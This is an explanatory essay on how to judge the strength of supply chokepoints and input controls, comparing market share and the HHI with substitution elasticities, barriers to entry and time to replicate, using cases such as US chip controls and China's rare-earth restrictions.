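# Measuring the strength of supply chokepoints by substitutes, barriers to entry and time to replicate

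## What is a supply chokepoint, and when does a control on it work?

A supply chokepoint is an input, such as a chemical, a metal or an advanced computer chip, that one country or coalition can withhold and that its users cannot soon replace. Governments have long used such inputs to put pressure on rivals. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) gives the example of CoCom, the Cold War committee that listed nuclear, military and industrial goods to keep out of Soviet hands. More recently, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and China has restricted sales of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Some of these controls do serious damage while others do little more than send the buyer to a different seller, and a government would like to know which to expect before it acts.

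By one account, market share is a poor guide to the strength of a supply chokepoint, and three other things predict it better: whether users have substitutes, how much less they buy when the price rises, and how much money and time a new supplier would need to replace the old one. Market share is still the usual measure, since a country that makes 80 per cent of something seems to hold power over everyone who uses it.

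Suppose three refiners supply the whole world with a certain metal. The refiner in country A makes 70 per cent of it, the one in country B makes 20 per cent and the one in country C makes 10 per cent. A factory in country D uses ten tonnes a month and buys seven from A, two from B and one from C.

If A's government forbids its refiner to sell to the factory, it imposes an *input control*, a restriction on supplying a good, service or technology that someone else needs. Country A is the *controller*, and the factory, or D's government behind it, is the *target*. The refiners in B and C are *outside suppliers*, which the controller cannot stop. The *controlled share* is the fraction of the target's supply that the controller can cut off, here 70 per cent. It can differ from the controller's share of the world market. If B's government joins the control, the controlled share rises to 90 per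 cent, even if no refiner gains or loses a customer elsewhere. If the factory had bought everything from A, the controlled share would have been 100 per cent from the start.

These numbers don't settle whether the metal is a chokepoint, because that depends on how soon the factory can replace the missing seven tonnes a month. The loss that a control causes the target is its *bite*, which has a size and a duration. The crudest way to measure bite is in missing tonnes. If the refiners in B and C have idle furnaces and can fill the whole gap after three months, the factory goes short by 21 tonnes, or by only 7 if it had 14 tonnes in its warehouse. If their furnaces are already full and a new refinery takes four years to build, the factory goes short by 336 tonnes, or by 322 with the same warehouse stock. With that stock, the bite is 46 times as large in the second case, although the market shares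 on the day the control began were the same in both. The period from the start of a control until the target has an adequate new source is the *time to replicate*, which is three months in the first case and 48 months in the second.

Missing tonnes are only a rough measure of a factory's loss. A factory that can redesign its product to use half the metal loses less than the count implies. A factory that pays an outside supplier double loses money even if it gets every tonne it needs. A factory that cannot make its product without a few grams of the metal may lose its whole output, which can be worth far more than the metal.

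### What "it worked" means

Whether a shortfall of 7 tonnes or 322 tonnes is enough depends on A's aim. A control can have at least four aims, and a shortfall that is enough for one may not be enough for another.

The most demanding aim is to deny the target an activity altogether. Suppose the factory makes cookware and also a missile part, and A cares only about the missile part. A 70 per cent cut probably fails, because the factory still receives three tonnes a month and can stop making pans and use all of it for missiles. Denial requires A to control close to 100 per cent of the supply, unless the activity needs more of the input than the target can still get. The shortage must also last as long as the activity matters.

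Delay is a less demanding goal. If A wants its own missile programme to stay two years ahead, the control works as long as the factory needs at least two years to find the metal elsewhere, even if it eventually does. American chip controls on China have had roughly this purpose. *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026), an essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, on keeping "as large of a lead as possible". The fact that China is building its own chip industry is therefore not enough to show that the controls failed. A critic would have to show that China caught up sooner than it otherwise would have, or too soon for the lead to be useful.

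Raising the target's costs is easier still. If the factory keeps every production line running but has to buy metal from B at a premium through a middleman, the control has still achieved A's goal.

Extracting a concession differs from the other three because the control may work without taking effect. Clayton and colleagues treat this as a choice by the target, which gives way only if it expects to lose less by conceding than by refusing. The loss it expects from refusing therefore limits what the controller can demand. If the factory's government expects to lose 7 tonnes of metal, A may get a minor trade favour; if it expects to lose 322, A can ask for much more. The strongest threats make the target comply before any cut-off, so a list of controls that governments actually imposed leans towards the weaker ones, which makes it harder to learn from past cases.

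China's rare-earth controls of 2025 show how much the judgement of whether a control worked can depend on its aim. That April, Beijing answered new American tariffs by restricting exports. According to Fishman, Ford temporarily closed a car factory within weeks because it lacked magnets, and Washington agreed to scale back the tariffs in exchange for a suspension of the controls. Later in the year, China announced a wider restriction and the United States withdrew a tightening of its own export rules. The controls quickly won concessions both times, but they would count for little as an attempt at denial, because they interrupted supply only briefly and the United States has since begun organising allies to build other sources.

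Researchers who study sanctions, which include input controls, draw a similar distinction. Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, separate sanctions meant to coerce the target into changing its behaviour from those meant to constrain it or send a signal. They report that United Nations targeted sanctions, which fall on particular people, groups or sectors, were effective 27 per cent of the time when meant to constrain or signal and 10 per cent when meant to coerce. These figures are old, since researchers completed the database behind them in 2013, according to the Global Governance Centre's *UN Targeted Sanctions Databases* page. Many of the cases were also asset freezes and travel bans, which don't withhold an input. For input controls, the gap between the two aims is more informative than either percentage.

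The same authors find that about 40 per cent of successes in changing behaviour come in the first year of a sanctions regime, while at least 60 per cent of failures last more than three years. Their explanation is that, given time, the target adjusts by moving labour and capital and finding new partners. That is plausible and fits the arithmetic of bite, but some of the pattern must come from how governments behave. They lift sanctions that have succeeded and keep those that have not, so failures would tend to last longer even if targets never adjusted.

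Aims can also conflict. Fishman argues that if Washington wants to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan by threatening a cut-off, it should let China grow more dependent on American technology and hold the threat in reserve. If it wants to make an attack harder to carry out, it should cut China off now. One policy cannot do both well. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for the policy institute Chatham House, report a related concern among scholars and policymakers that multiple or competing goals create unrealistic expectations of sanctions and undermine them over the long term. A forecast that a control "will work" therefore means nothing unless it specifies the aim and a date.

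### Market share and the HHI

Market shares are easy to find and compare, and economists' standard way to combine them into one number is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all suppliers. For the metal, the HHI is 70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400. The index ranges from near zero, for a market with a great many tiny sellers, to 10,000, for a market with a single seller.

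An HHI of 5,400 is easier to interpret when converted to a "numbers equivalent". *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019) describes this as the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index. It equals 10,000 divided by the HHI. For the metal market it is about 1.85, so the market has three refiners but is as concentrated as one with slightly fewer than two equal refiners. The 2010 American merger guidelines presumed that a merger was likely to enhance market power if it raised the index by more than 200 points to above 2,500, which is the index for four equal firms.

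The index is now mainly used to judge mergers, but it began as a measure of power between nations. The economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945 to explain how Germany had used trade to gain power over its neighbours. He reasoned that a country that trades mostly with a few partners depends on them, and he devised an index of that concentration. Adajar and colleagues note that his version was the square root of today's. Orris Herfindahl, unaware of Hirschman's work, devised the index again in a 1950 doctoral thesis on the American steel industry, and economists who study firms adopted it from him.

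The HHI has two weaknesses for someone planning a control. First, it squares market shares, which gives small suppliers almost no weight. The refiner in C contributes 100 of the 5,400 points, under 2 per cent, yet C may be the country whose spare furnaces keep the factory open. Adajar and colleagues make the same point about ordinary markets, where a small firm can discipline a large one while adding little to the index. Second, the index leaves out alliances. If B joins A's control, the factory's position gets much worse, but the HHI stays at 5,400 unless the analyst counts A and B as one supplier, which raises it to 8,200.

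Even for judging prices and profits, the HHI needs to be combined with the *demand elasticity*, the percentage fall in the quantity used for each one per cent rise in price. In a textbook model in which rival firms sell an identical product and each sets its output taking the others' output as given, the share of industry revenue left over after variable costs equals the HHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by this elasticity. With an HHI of 0.54, sellers keep 54 per cent of revenue if the elasticity is 1, but only 18 per cent if it is 3, because buyers then cut their purchases more when the price rises. Adajar and colleagues, who defend the HHI as a measure of concentration, call its link to market power "equivocal".

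### What turns a large share into a chokepoint

Recent definitions of a chokepoint require more than a large market share. Fishman sets three conditions: a single country or a coalition of close allies must hold a dominant, concentrated share of the market; substitutes must be unavailable in the short term; and the controller must be able to harm the target substantially while suffering little harm itself.

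He requires a market share close to a monopoly. In his examples, the dollar is used in nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China does roughly 90 per cent of rare-earth refining.

Fishman uses medical masks to show why the second condition is needed. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and domestic producers met less than a tenth of demand. When China curbed exports at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, American shelves emptied. By the summer masks were plentiful, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks, the kind that filters fine particles. Refined rare earths are harder to replace, since a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production. Fishman concludes that masks were never a chokepoint. That is right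 if the aim was to keep Americans without masks, but the shortage lasted for months during an epidemic, which would have been enough for a country that wanted only a few months of disruption. The length of "the short term" therefore depends on the aim of the control.

The third condition concerns the controller's own losses. Fishman compares China's 2024 earnings from rare-earth exports, about $3.4 billion, with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that the United States would lose 2.2 per cent of GDP, more than $600 billion, if it lost 30 per cent of its supply of one rare earth, neodymium. The gap would remain wide even if the figures contained a large error, though this compares a sales figure with the output of a model, which must assume something about how well users can do without the metal. The controller's losses mostly affect whether it will impose a control and keep it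 in place, and have less effect on how badly the target fares while the control lasts.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, use a shorter definition, in which the controller has a dominant share of the input in the targeted economy and alternatives are hard to find. Using the share in the targeted economy, rather than in the world market, is an improvement. They also argue that leverage grows disproportionately as the share nears 100 per cent, and that at 85 per cent a target already has meaningful options. This seems to conflict with Fishman's list, which counts Nvidia's 85 per cent share as an effective monopoly. Both could be right if the other 15 per cent of AI chips are poor replacements for Nvidia's, or if their makers are subject to the same government, but we can't determine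 either from market share.

A target can lack alternatives because nobody else makes the input or because what others make will not do the job, a distinction Clayton and colleagues drew in their 2025 paper. Mertens adds in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability* that this varies among a single firm's products, so one may be a strong chokepoint while buyers can easily replace the rest. A share calculated for all "semiconductors" or "chemicals" is therefore likely to overstate the strength of some chokepoints and understate that of others.

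To judge a control in advance, an analyst has to measure several things for one product and one target. The controlled share gives the size of the initial gap. Substitutes and demand determine how much of that gap the target feels, since users may switch to another material or use less. Barriers to entry, the obstacles that a new supplier faces and an established one does not, determine how long the gap lasts. A government that withholds AI chips usually cares less about the chips than about the models a rival could train with them. For AI controls, the analyst therefore also has to measure how many actors can already build a model of a given capability and how quickly the cost of building one falls for everyone else.

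## How well does market share predict the effect of a control?

Market share is easy to find and compare, and it rules out most of the controls that can't work. A controller that supplies 3 per cent of a factory's metal usually has little to withhold, because the other 97 per cent keeps arriving. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, a paper for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Dallas objects to using shares to measure American power over China, but he grants that high shares "may be necessary preconditions" for a control.

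Advocates of controls argue that China's dependence on imported chip technology, together with American and allied influence over the supply chain, creates "a potent weapon", according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article that questions their view. Whether a large market share is enough to make a control that powerful depends on how market share translates into losses for the target.

### A formula for the loss

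Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, derive a formula from a standard model of trade. In the model, each country's version of an input is slightly different, so Japanese and German machine tools, for example, can only partly replace each other. The controlled share, *w*, is here the fraction of the target's spending on a basket of foreign inputs that goes to suppliers the controller can cut off. The *elasticity of substitution*, *s*, measures how readily users switch between suppliers when relative prices change. At an elasticity of 6, a 1 per cent rise in one country's price relative to another's cuts relative purchases from it by about 6 per cent.

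The formula gives the rise in the basket's price index, which is the cost of buying enough foreign inputs, in whatever mix, to do a given amount of work. In the model, the index raised to the power 1 − *s* is a sum with one term for each supplying country, and each country's term is the same fraction of the sum as its share of spending. Withholding the controlled inputs removes a fraction *w* of the sum and leaves 1 − *w*. Solving for the index gives:

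new index ÷ old index = (1 / (1 − *w*))^(1 / (*s* − 1))

In this case, costs rise because the user has to do the same work with less suitable versions, even though no remaining supplier raises its price.

For the factory that buys 70 per cent of its metal from country A, 1/(1 − *w*) is 1/0.3, or 3.33. If *s* is 6, the exponent is 1/5 and the basket costs 1.27 times as much after the cut-off. If *s* is 1.78, the exponent is 1/0.78 and it costs 4.7 times as much. Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for finance, basing both on earlier studies.

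| Controlled share | Cost of the basket at *s* = 6 (goods) | Cost of the basket at *s* = 1.78 (finance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.02 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.15 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 1.6 times | 19 times |
| 99% | 2.5 times | 367 times |

The controller's power rises steeply as it nears full control. In finance, increasing its share from 10 to 50 per cent raises the cost from 1.1 to 2.4 times its old level, while increasing it from 90 to 99 per cent raises the cost from 19 to 367 times. Unlike the HHI, the formula also accounts for alliances. If country B joins A's control of the metal, the cost of the basket at the lower elasticity rises from 4.7 to 19 times its old level.

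The elasticity can also offset a large difference in share. A controller with 99 per cent of an input that has decent substitutes raises costs by about as much as one with 50 per cent of an input that has poor ones (2.5 against 2.4 times). As *s* falls towards 1, even a tiny share becomes powerful, because the user can't produce anything without every version of the input. At an elasticity of 1.05, a controller with 3 per cent of the supply nearly doubles the cost of the basket. Small shares are therefore not always harmless, but the exceptions require an input with almost no substitutes.

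### From the basket to the economy

A 19-fold rise in the cost of foreign finance raises firms' total costs by much less, because foreign finance is a small part of what they buy. To estimate the loss to the economy, Clayton and colleagues also account for how easily firms switch to domestic inputs, the share of each sector's spending that goes abroad, and each sector's share of total costs. They measure this loss as the fall in profits of final-goods producers, in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes.

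In the average country in 2019, finance took 5 per cent of spending, and 17 per cent of that went to foreign suppliers. Under the full formula with these averages, a controller can inflict a loss of about 26 log points if it holds 99 per cent of foreign finance, 11.5 if it holds 90 per cent and 7.7 if it holds 80 per cent. Goods and other services took the remaining 95 per cent of spending, and 21 per cent of that went abroad. For these, the same three shares give losses of 37, 26 and 20 log points.

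The main policy claim of Clayton and colleagues is that an alternative supplier with 10 per cent of the market lets a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the coercion. Some American policymakers take comfort from China's small share of world finance, but Clayton and colleagues call this reasoning "correct about market shares but wrong about power". The averages for finance support their claim. When the alternative grows from 1 to 10 per cent, the loss falls by more than half, and another ten points of growth cut the remaining loss by only a third. For goods, which have better substitutes, growth from 1 to 10 per cent cuts the loss by less than a third, so the claim depends on the elasticity. The 11.5 points of loss that remain in finance are also large, more than Clayton and colleagues estimate China could inflict on any country in their tables.

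Russia is their example of a target that diversified. Their preferred data put the American-led coalition's share of Russia's foreign financial services at about 93 per cent before 2014 and about 84 per cent after Moscow began building alternatives. Together with Russia's lower spending on foreign finance, this drop implies that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. But the data are poor. Another source shows the coalition's share almost stable over the same period, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

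### What the estimates show

The paper estimates the loss each country would suffer if the United States or China stopped selling it anything. It makes the same estimate for an American coalition, which includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and for a much smaller Chinese one. The table gives some of the results for 2019, in log points of profit.

| Target | Cut-off by the US alone | Cut-off by the American coalition | Cut-off by China alone |
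| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | 13.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 |
| Singapore | 6.2 | 34.0 | 7.8 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| Russia | 0.8 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| China | 0.6 | 4.2 | – |
| United States | – | – | 1.0 |

China's power comes almost entirely from goods. Finance accounts for less than 0.1 of the 6.8 points China could inflict on Vietnam. The American coalition gets far more of its power from finance, which accounts for 27 of the 37 points it could inflict on the United Arab Emirates. For the average country, finance makes up 5 per cent of spending but about 40 per cent of the coalition's power, because the coalition controls 78 per cent of foreign finance and substitutes are poor.

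Profits are only about a fifth of income in the model, so the loss to a whole economy is smaller still, at about 0.2 per cent of national income for the United States in a Chinese cut-off. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the concessions China won with its rare-earth controls in 2025. It is also about a tenth of the loss that US Geological Survey researchers expect from a 30 per cent cut in America's supply of neodymium alone. Losing part of the supply of one metal can't cost ten times as much as losing everything China sells, so the two models must be measuring different things.

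Part of the difference comes from using broad sectors. The main estimates group all goods and non-financial services together, so a near-monopoly in magnets is hidden in a modest average. The paper acknowledges that its sectors may hide Chinese control of rare earths. Splitting the economy into 45 sectors gives broadly similar results, but that is still far too few to isolate neodymium.

Time probably explains more of it. The model lets every firm rearrange its purchases completely, so it describes the medium run and leaves out the months when factories stand idle. It also leaves out the time needed to build new capacity, which the paper lists as future work. The model treats the target as a small economy whose purchases don't affect world prices, so outside suppliers can sell it as much as it wants at the old price. This is doubtful for a buyer as large as China or the United States, and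 a real cut-off would hurt more than the estimate if the remaining sellers ran short.

In the metal example, *s* is very high because refined metal is nearly identical whoever makes it, so the formula gives almost no loss whether A controls 70 or 95 per cent of the supply. That is roughly right if the refiners in B and C have idle furnaces, but the formula gives the same answer if their furnaces are full and the factory goes short for four years. The formula improves on market share by accounting for substitutes, but it doesn't measure how long the shortage lasts.

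The formula also needs an elasticity for each input, and economists disagree about these. The paper lists two published estimates for motor vehicles, 2.01 and 9.66. For a controller with 90 per cent of foreign supply, the lower estimate implies that the basket costs 9.8 times as much after a cut-off, and the higher implies 1.3 times. The paper reports similar broad patterns with either set of estimates, although American power comes out higher with one of them. That similarity doesn't help an analyst studying a single industry, who might reasonably trust the share more than the elasticity. The model also holds each elasticity constant however large the cut, which the paper describes as unrealistic when the elasticity is very low and the loss is near total.

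### Errors in the share itself

A formula this steep magnifies any mistake in *w*, and there are several ways to get *w* wrong.

An analyst may define the market too widely or too narrowly. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, puts the US share of the world chip market at 47 per cent. According to Dallas, American firms or technologies account for more than 90 per cent of chip-design software and about 90 per cent of several kinds of deposition machine, which lay down thin films of material on a chip. All of these figures can be right, but only the narrow ones help a government estimate what it could achieve by withholding a product such as design software.

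Average market shares are especially misleading when a controller's power does not rise in proportion to its share. Suppose a controller supplies 99 per cent of one metal and 9 per cent of another, and the target spends the same on each. At an elasticity of 6, the average share of 54 per cent implies a cost increase of about 17 per cent, but the cost of the first metal rises by 150 per cent. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) reach a similar conclusion about American supply chains in *Hidden Exposure*. They find that the United States gets more than 80 per cent of its industrial inputs at home, and they recommend looking for danger in individual products rather than in manufacturing as a whole.

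A coalition's market share can also include allies who won't join the control. The think tank CSIS (2025) notes that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all control key chokepoints in chip making. The American coalition could inflict an estimated loss on China nearly seven times what the United States could inflict alone. Because a coalition's power falls fastest just below full control, it can drop sharply if an ally with only a tenth of the supply refuses to join. An analyst should calculate the share with and without each doubtful ally.

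Finally, market share can miss countries that supply a product's parts. A phone assembled in Vietnam can be full of Chinese parts, but ordinary trade figures count it as a Vietnamese product. Baldwin and colleagues trace such inputs back through each stage of production. According to Brookings' summary of *Hidden Exposure*, this method shows that by 2018 China had become the most important foreign supplier to more than 90 per cent of American manufacturing sectors. Clayton and colleagues leave these indirect links out of their estimates, which is another reason to think the estimates understate China's power.

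Hidden inputs can increase American power too. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States restricts some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. A Taiwanese chip maker that uses American machines may have to refuse a Chinese customer, even though no American firm is selling anything. The American share of chip sales to China would then understate the share that Washington controls, provided it can enforce the rule.

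### The "mirage" argument

A careful analyst could in principle correct all of these errors by defining the product well, leaving out the doubtful allies and tracing the parts. Dallas thinks there is a more basic problem. In his account, share is a fair guide to power when one firm sells a finished product to another, the buyer then owns it, and the supply chain leads in a straight line to something the target must have. Many advanced technologies fail one or more of these conditions. Firms develop them jointly, give away some of the code and keep updating what they have sold. A target may also have several routes to the same end, so a market that looks like a chokepoint can turn out to be a "mirage".

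His main evidence is a comparison of two Chinese companies. Huawei, which makes telecommunications equipment and phones, designed its own chips with American software. SMIC, a contract chip manufacturer, made chips with American machines. American firms had very high shares of the markets for both the software and the machines, and the United States restricted both companies at around the same time. Dallas argues that if market share predicted the effect, they should have suffered about equally.

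Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, and it sold off its cheaper phone brand. SMIC's quarterly revenue more than doubled between late 2019 and late 2022, from 5.8 billion to 13 billion yuan, and its gross profit roughly quadrupled. Dallas attributes this contrast to how each product reaches its user. Chip designers rent their software on short licences, so a supplier can withdraw it at once, whereas a machine already installed in a Shanghai factory stays there. SMIC lost access to new advanced machines and American repair engineers, but it kept using the equipment it had. By 2023 it was using older equipment to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, which were more advanced than the controls were meant to allow.

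Two companies can't establish a general rule, and these two differed in other ways. Huawei lost far more than software, because the August 2020 rule aimed to cut it off from every chip made with American technology. Some of SMIC's gains came directly from Huawei's losses, as Chinese firms that could no longer buy abroad turned to SMIC. The Chinese state also gave SMIC funds and contracts. Revenue is also an odd test of controls meant to hold back Chinese technology, and SMIC did worse in technology than its accounts suggest. Dallas expects SMIC's method to go no further than 5-nanometre chips, with costs that only subsidies can cover. He thinks Huawei has better long-term prospects because it can move into software.

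Market share measures current sales, and a firm that already owns durable machines depends on those much less than a firm that rents its tools. A controller with a 90 per cent share can therefore affect a renting firm immediately, but takes much longer to affect one that owns its machines.

Dallas accepts that some chokepoints are real, including Android, Google's phone operating system, even though anyone may copy its basic code for free. After the United States made Google withhold regular updates and its own apps from Huawei, Huawei's phones lost much of their appeal outside China. A replacement would have to attract both app developers and users, and neither group wants to move first. When Huawei released its own system in 2021, engineers who examined it found that it was Android with a few labels changed. Dallas reports that Huawei was planning a version without any Android code, whose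 success or failure would be a good test of his argument. Google's other services also had high market shares in many countries, yet China replaced most of them after blocking them.

Dallas lists several ways round a chip control that don't involve smuggling the forbidden chips or making equivalents. Engineers might redesign a mobile network's base station to use older 28-nanometre chips instead of 14-nanometre ones. A Chinese company could train an AI model in a data centre outside China, because the rules when he wrote depended on where the chips were, not on who owned the company using them. Either way, the American share of advanced chip sales could stay at 100 per cent while the control failed. However, Dallas gives little evidence of how well or how often these methods work.

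He makes the same complaint about "foreign availability", the older principle that a control is pointless if the target can buy the item from someone else. American export rules set a more careful test for this than market share. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, asks whether the item is available from a non-American source, in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and at comparable quality. The questions about quantity and quality would have separated refiners with idle furnaces from those with full ones. The test still compares one item with another like it, so it would miss a redesigned base station that no longer needs the item.

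The Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), by Ansgar Baums, raises a different objection, that a control changes the market share it relies on. China set up a chip fund in 2014 that raised about $20 billion, and added $32 billion in 2019, but the results were poor. Baums attributes this largely to Chinese customers, who preferred better and cheaper foreign chips. The American controls took that choice away, which gave Chinese firms a reason to buy from local suppliers and help them improve. If he is right, a high market share partly reflects what customers prefer when they can choose, so it overstates how much they need the supplier once a control cuts them off.

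Baums's evidence consists mostly of interviews, company statements and press reports, and it shows Chinese firms trying to replace American products more clearly than it shows them succeeding. He also complains that policymakers never defined or tested the idea of a chokepoint. That criticism was fair in early 2024, but it applies equally to his own claim that chokepoints don't last long, since he doesn't estimate how long they last.

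One reply from defenders of the controls is to be more specific about where American power lies. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, divides China's AI chip problem into high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) and the manufacture of logic chips, which do the calculations. It concedes that the United States has "limited direct leverage" over memory and packaging, and claims decisive American power only over logic chips. This is a better argument than one based on the American share of the whole chip industry, and it accepts much of the critics' case.

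The other reply is that computing power is unusual. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that China already has advantages in data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, which leaves computing as one of the few inputs to AI that are both scarce and open to control. It also cites the large American share of the world's computing capacity, but the argument depends more on scarcity, because the American share would matter little if Chinese firms could get enough computing power elsewhere.

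The two sides disagree less about the immediate effect of the controls than their language suggests. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls limit China's access to the most advanced technology in the short term while speeding up its replacement of foreign suppliers. Whether that counts as success depends on how long Washington wants its lead to last. Market share when a control begins can't settle this dispute, which is about how quickly that share will fall.

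## Can the target's users find a substitute or use less?

A control weakens as users of the input learn to manage without it. The factory in country D, which has lost the seven tonnes of metal a month it bought from country A, can respond in four ways. An analyst can estimate in advance how well each would work, but each estimate needs different evidence.

The factory can buy the same metal from another refiner. The analyst needs to know how many tonnes the refiners in B and C could add and at what price, and how long the factory would take to test and approve their metal.

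A factory can switch to a different metal. Engineers can test how well the product works with the new metal, and economists can check how much other factories switched in the past when one metal became more expensive than the other.

A user can redesign its product to need less of the metal, or none. The evidence is the weight of metal per unit of output and how far it fell after earlier price rises. Dallas's example of a base station rebuilt around older chips is this kind of redesign.

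Finally, it can give up its least valuable uses, as when the factory stops making pans to save metal for missile parts. To measure this, the analyst lists the uses, estimates the value of a tonne in each, and adds up the tonnes that users could do without. Krishnan makes a rough estimate of this kind for gallium, a metal used in electronics, in *How to Score Economic Security*, an essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk. He estimates that about 40 per cent of American consumption goes into power devices for civilian uses such as car charging, where makers could switch to silicon carbide or accept worse performance within months. That figure combines switching materials with accepting a poorer product. It is also an upper limit, reached only if every maker of these devices took part.

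### Estimates from past price changes

Economists usually summarise such responses as elasticities, which they estimate from what buyers did when prices changed. This is difficult because prices and purchases affect each other. If a country's steel imports surge, its steel makers may lobby for a tariff, and the data will then show high tariffs alongside high imports, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

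Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, get round this with a World Trade Organization rule that a member must charge all other members the same tariff on a product, except for partners in special trade agreements. So when a country raises a tariff because of one large exporter, it also raises it on small exporters that had nothing to do with the decision. Boehm and colleagues track these small exporters' sales against those of exporters whose trade agreements shielded them from the change. Their data cover 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories from 1995 to 2018.

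"The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities" finds that a tariff that adds 1 per cent to the cost of a product reduces the value of imports, not counting the tariff, by 0.76 per cent in the following year. The reduction grows to about 2 per cent over seven to ten years. This long-run figure ranges from 0.75 to 5 per cent across 11 broad groups of products.

Boehm and colleagues infer from the slow response that exporters' adjustment costs rise steeply with the speed of the change, so exporters spread the change over years. Buyers also have reasons to be slow, since they have signed contracts, set up their machines for one material and promised their own customers a certain quality.

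Earlier estimates, mostly between 3 and 7, come from comparing countries at a single time. Boehm and colleagues reproduce them with the same method and then show that much of the apparent response reflects lasting tastes. If a country's buyers have always liked a foreign product, its government may keep the tariff on it low, and the high sales then look like a reaction to the low tariff. Removing such fixed differences cuts the estimate to about 1, and correcting for lobbying raises it to about 2.

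Controls look much stronger when the elasticity of substitution is lower. Clayton and colleagues used an elasticity of 6 for goods, but in the simplest trade models, Boehm and colleagues' long-run figure for the response to tariffs implies 2. In the basket formula, using 2 instead of 6 raises the cost multiplier for losing 90 per cent of foreign supply from 1.6 to 10. Boehm and colleagues warn, however, that in many other models the response to tariffs does not equal the elasticity of substitution.

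Tariff estimates are also an uncertain guide to how users respond to a cut-off. They may overstate how slowly users adjust, because a firm whose costs rise by 2 per cent has little reason to hurry, while a firm about to close will pay for air freight and weekend engineering work. They may also understate how hard it is to adjust, because a small tariff moves only the buyers who can switch most easily, while a cut-off forces all of them to. An analyst can be more confident in the ratio of the long-run response to the first-year response, about 2.6, than in either estimate alone.

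### Why a cheap input can stop a factory

Elasticities for broad product groups can miss a cheap part that has no replacement. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, use a production model to compare the immediate damage from losing an input with the damage after everyone has adjusted.

Their example is the market for integrated circuits, worth about $500 billion a year. If productivity in chip making drops by 5 per cent, then in the long run chips cost about 5 per cent more to make, and the world loses around $25 billion. In the short run, the missing 5 per cent of chips prevents firms from finishing 5 per cent of all the products that contain them. Those products are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is around $250 billion, ten times as much.

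Elliott and Jackson treat the short-run figure as an upper limit. The loss is smaller if some manufacturers buy the input from several suppliers, or if rival manufacturers make the same product in a way that doesn't need it. Between the two extremes they describe a medium run, in which supply is still short but prices have had time to adjust, so the remaining chips go to the products that earn most from them. This is the fourth response, giving up low-value uses. It reduces the loss more when uses differ widely in value, and not at all when they are equally valuable. In the very short run contracts can prevent even this. For example, a supplier that has promised its chips to a maker of cheap toys can't sell them to a car maker that would pay more.

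In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (2016), Barrot and Sauvagnat tested whether the damage from losing a supplier depends on how hard it is to replace. They used natural disasters as accidental supply cut-offs, taking 41 in the United States between 1978 and 2013 that each lasted less than 30 days and did more than $1 billion of damage. They could tell who supplied whom because American rules require listed companies to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 per cent of their sales. They left out supplier-customer pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, so that the same disaster would rarely hit both.

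When a disaster hit a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by about 3 percentage points, from an average of 10 per cent, or by about 2 points with the most statistical controls. The drop was largest three to four quarters after the disaster. It was far larger than the suppliers' share of their customers' production costs, only about 2.5 per cent, would suggest. Customers didn't make up the lost sales later. Barrot and Sauvagnat estimate that each dollar of sales a supplier lost led to $2.40 in lost sales for its customers.

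They then separated suppliers whose inputs are *specific*, meaning hard for the customer to get elsewhere, from the rest. They measured this in three ways, each time counting a supplier as specific if it was above the median. The measures were the share of its industry's goods that are differentiated, rather than standard goods sold on an exchange or at a published price; its research spending relative to sales; and the number of patents it had recently obtained. The table shows the fall in customers' sales growth, in percentage points.

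| Measure of specificity | Disaster hits a non-specific supplier | Disaster hits a specific supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differentiated goods | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Research spending | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Patents | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Losing a maker of differentiated goods halved customers' average growth, while losing a maker of standard goods had almost no effect on it. The other two measures show a smaller gap, but in both, growth fell about twice as much after the loss of a specific supplier as after the loss of another supplier. Greater damage to specific suppliers doesn't explain the difference, since Barrot and Sauvagnat found that disasters hurt these suppliers slightly less, if anything.

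They also found that customers did not suffer visibly more when the disaster hit a larger part of the supplier's industry, whereas the kind of input made a large difference. This is unusually direct evidence for choosing between market share and substitutes as measures of a chokepoint. But the median disaster in the sample affected 8 per cent of the industry's sales, so the data don't show what happens when 90 per cent disappears, which is the kind of case that matters most to a controller.

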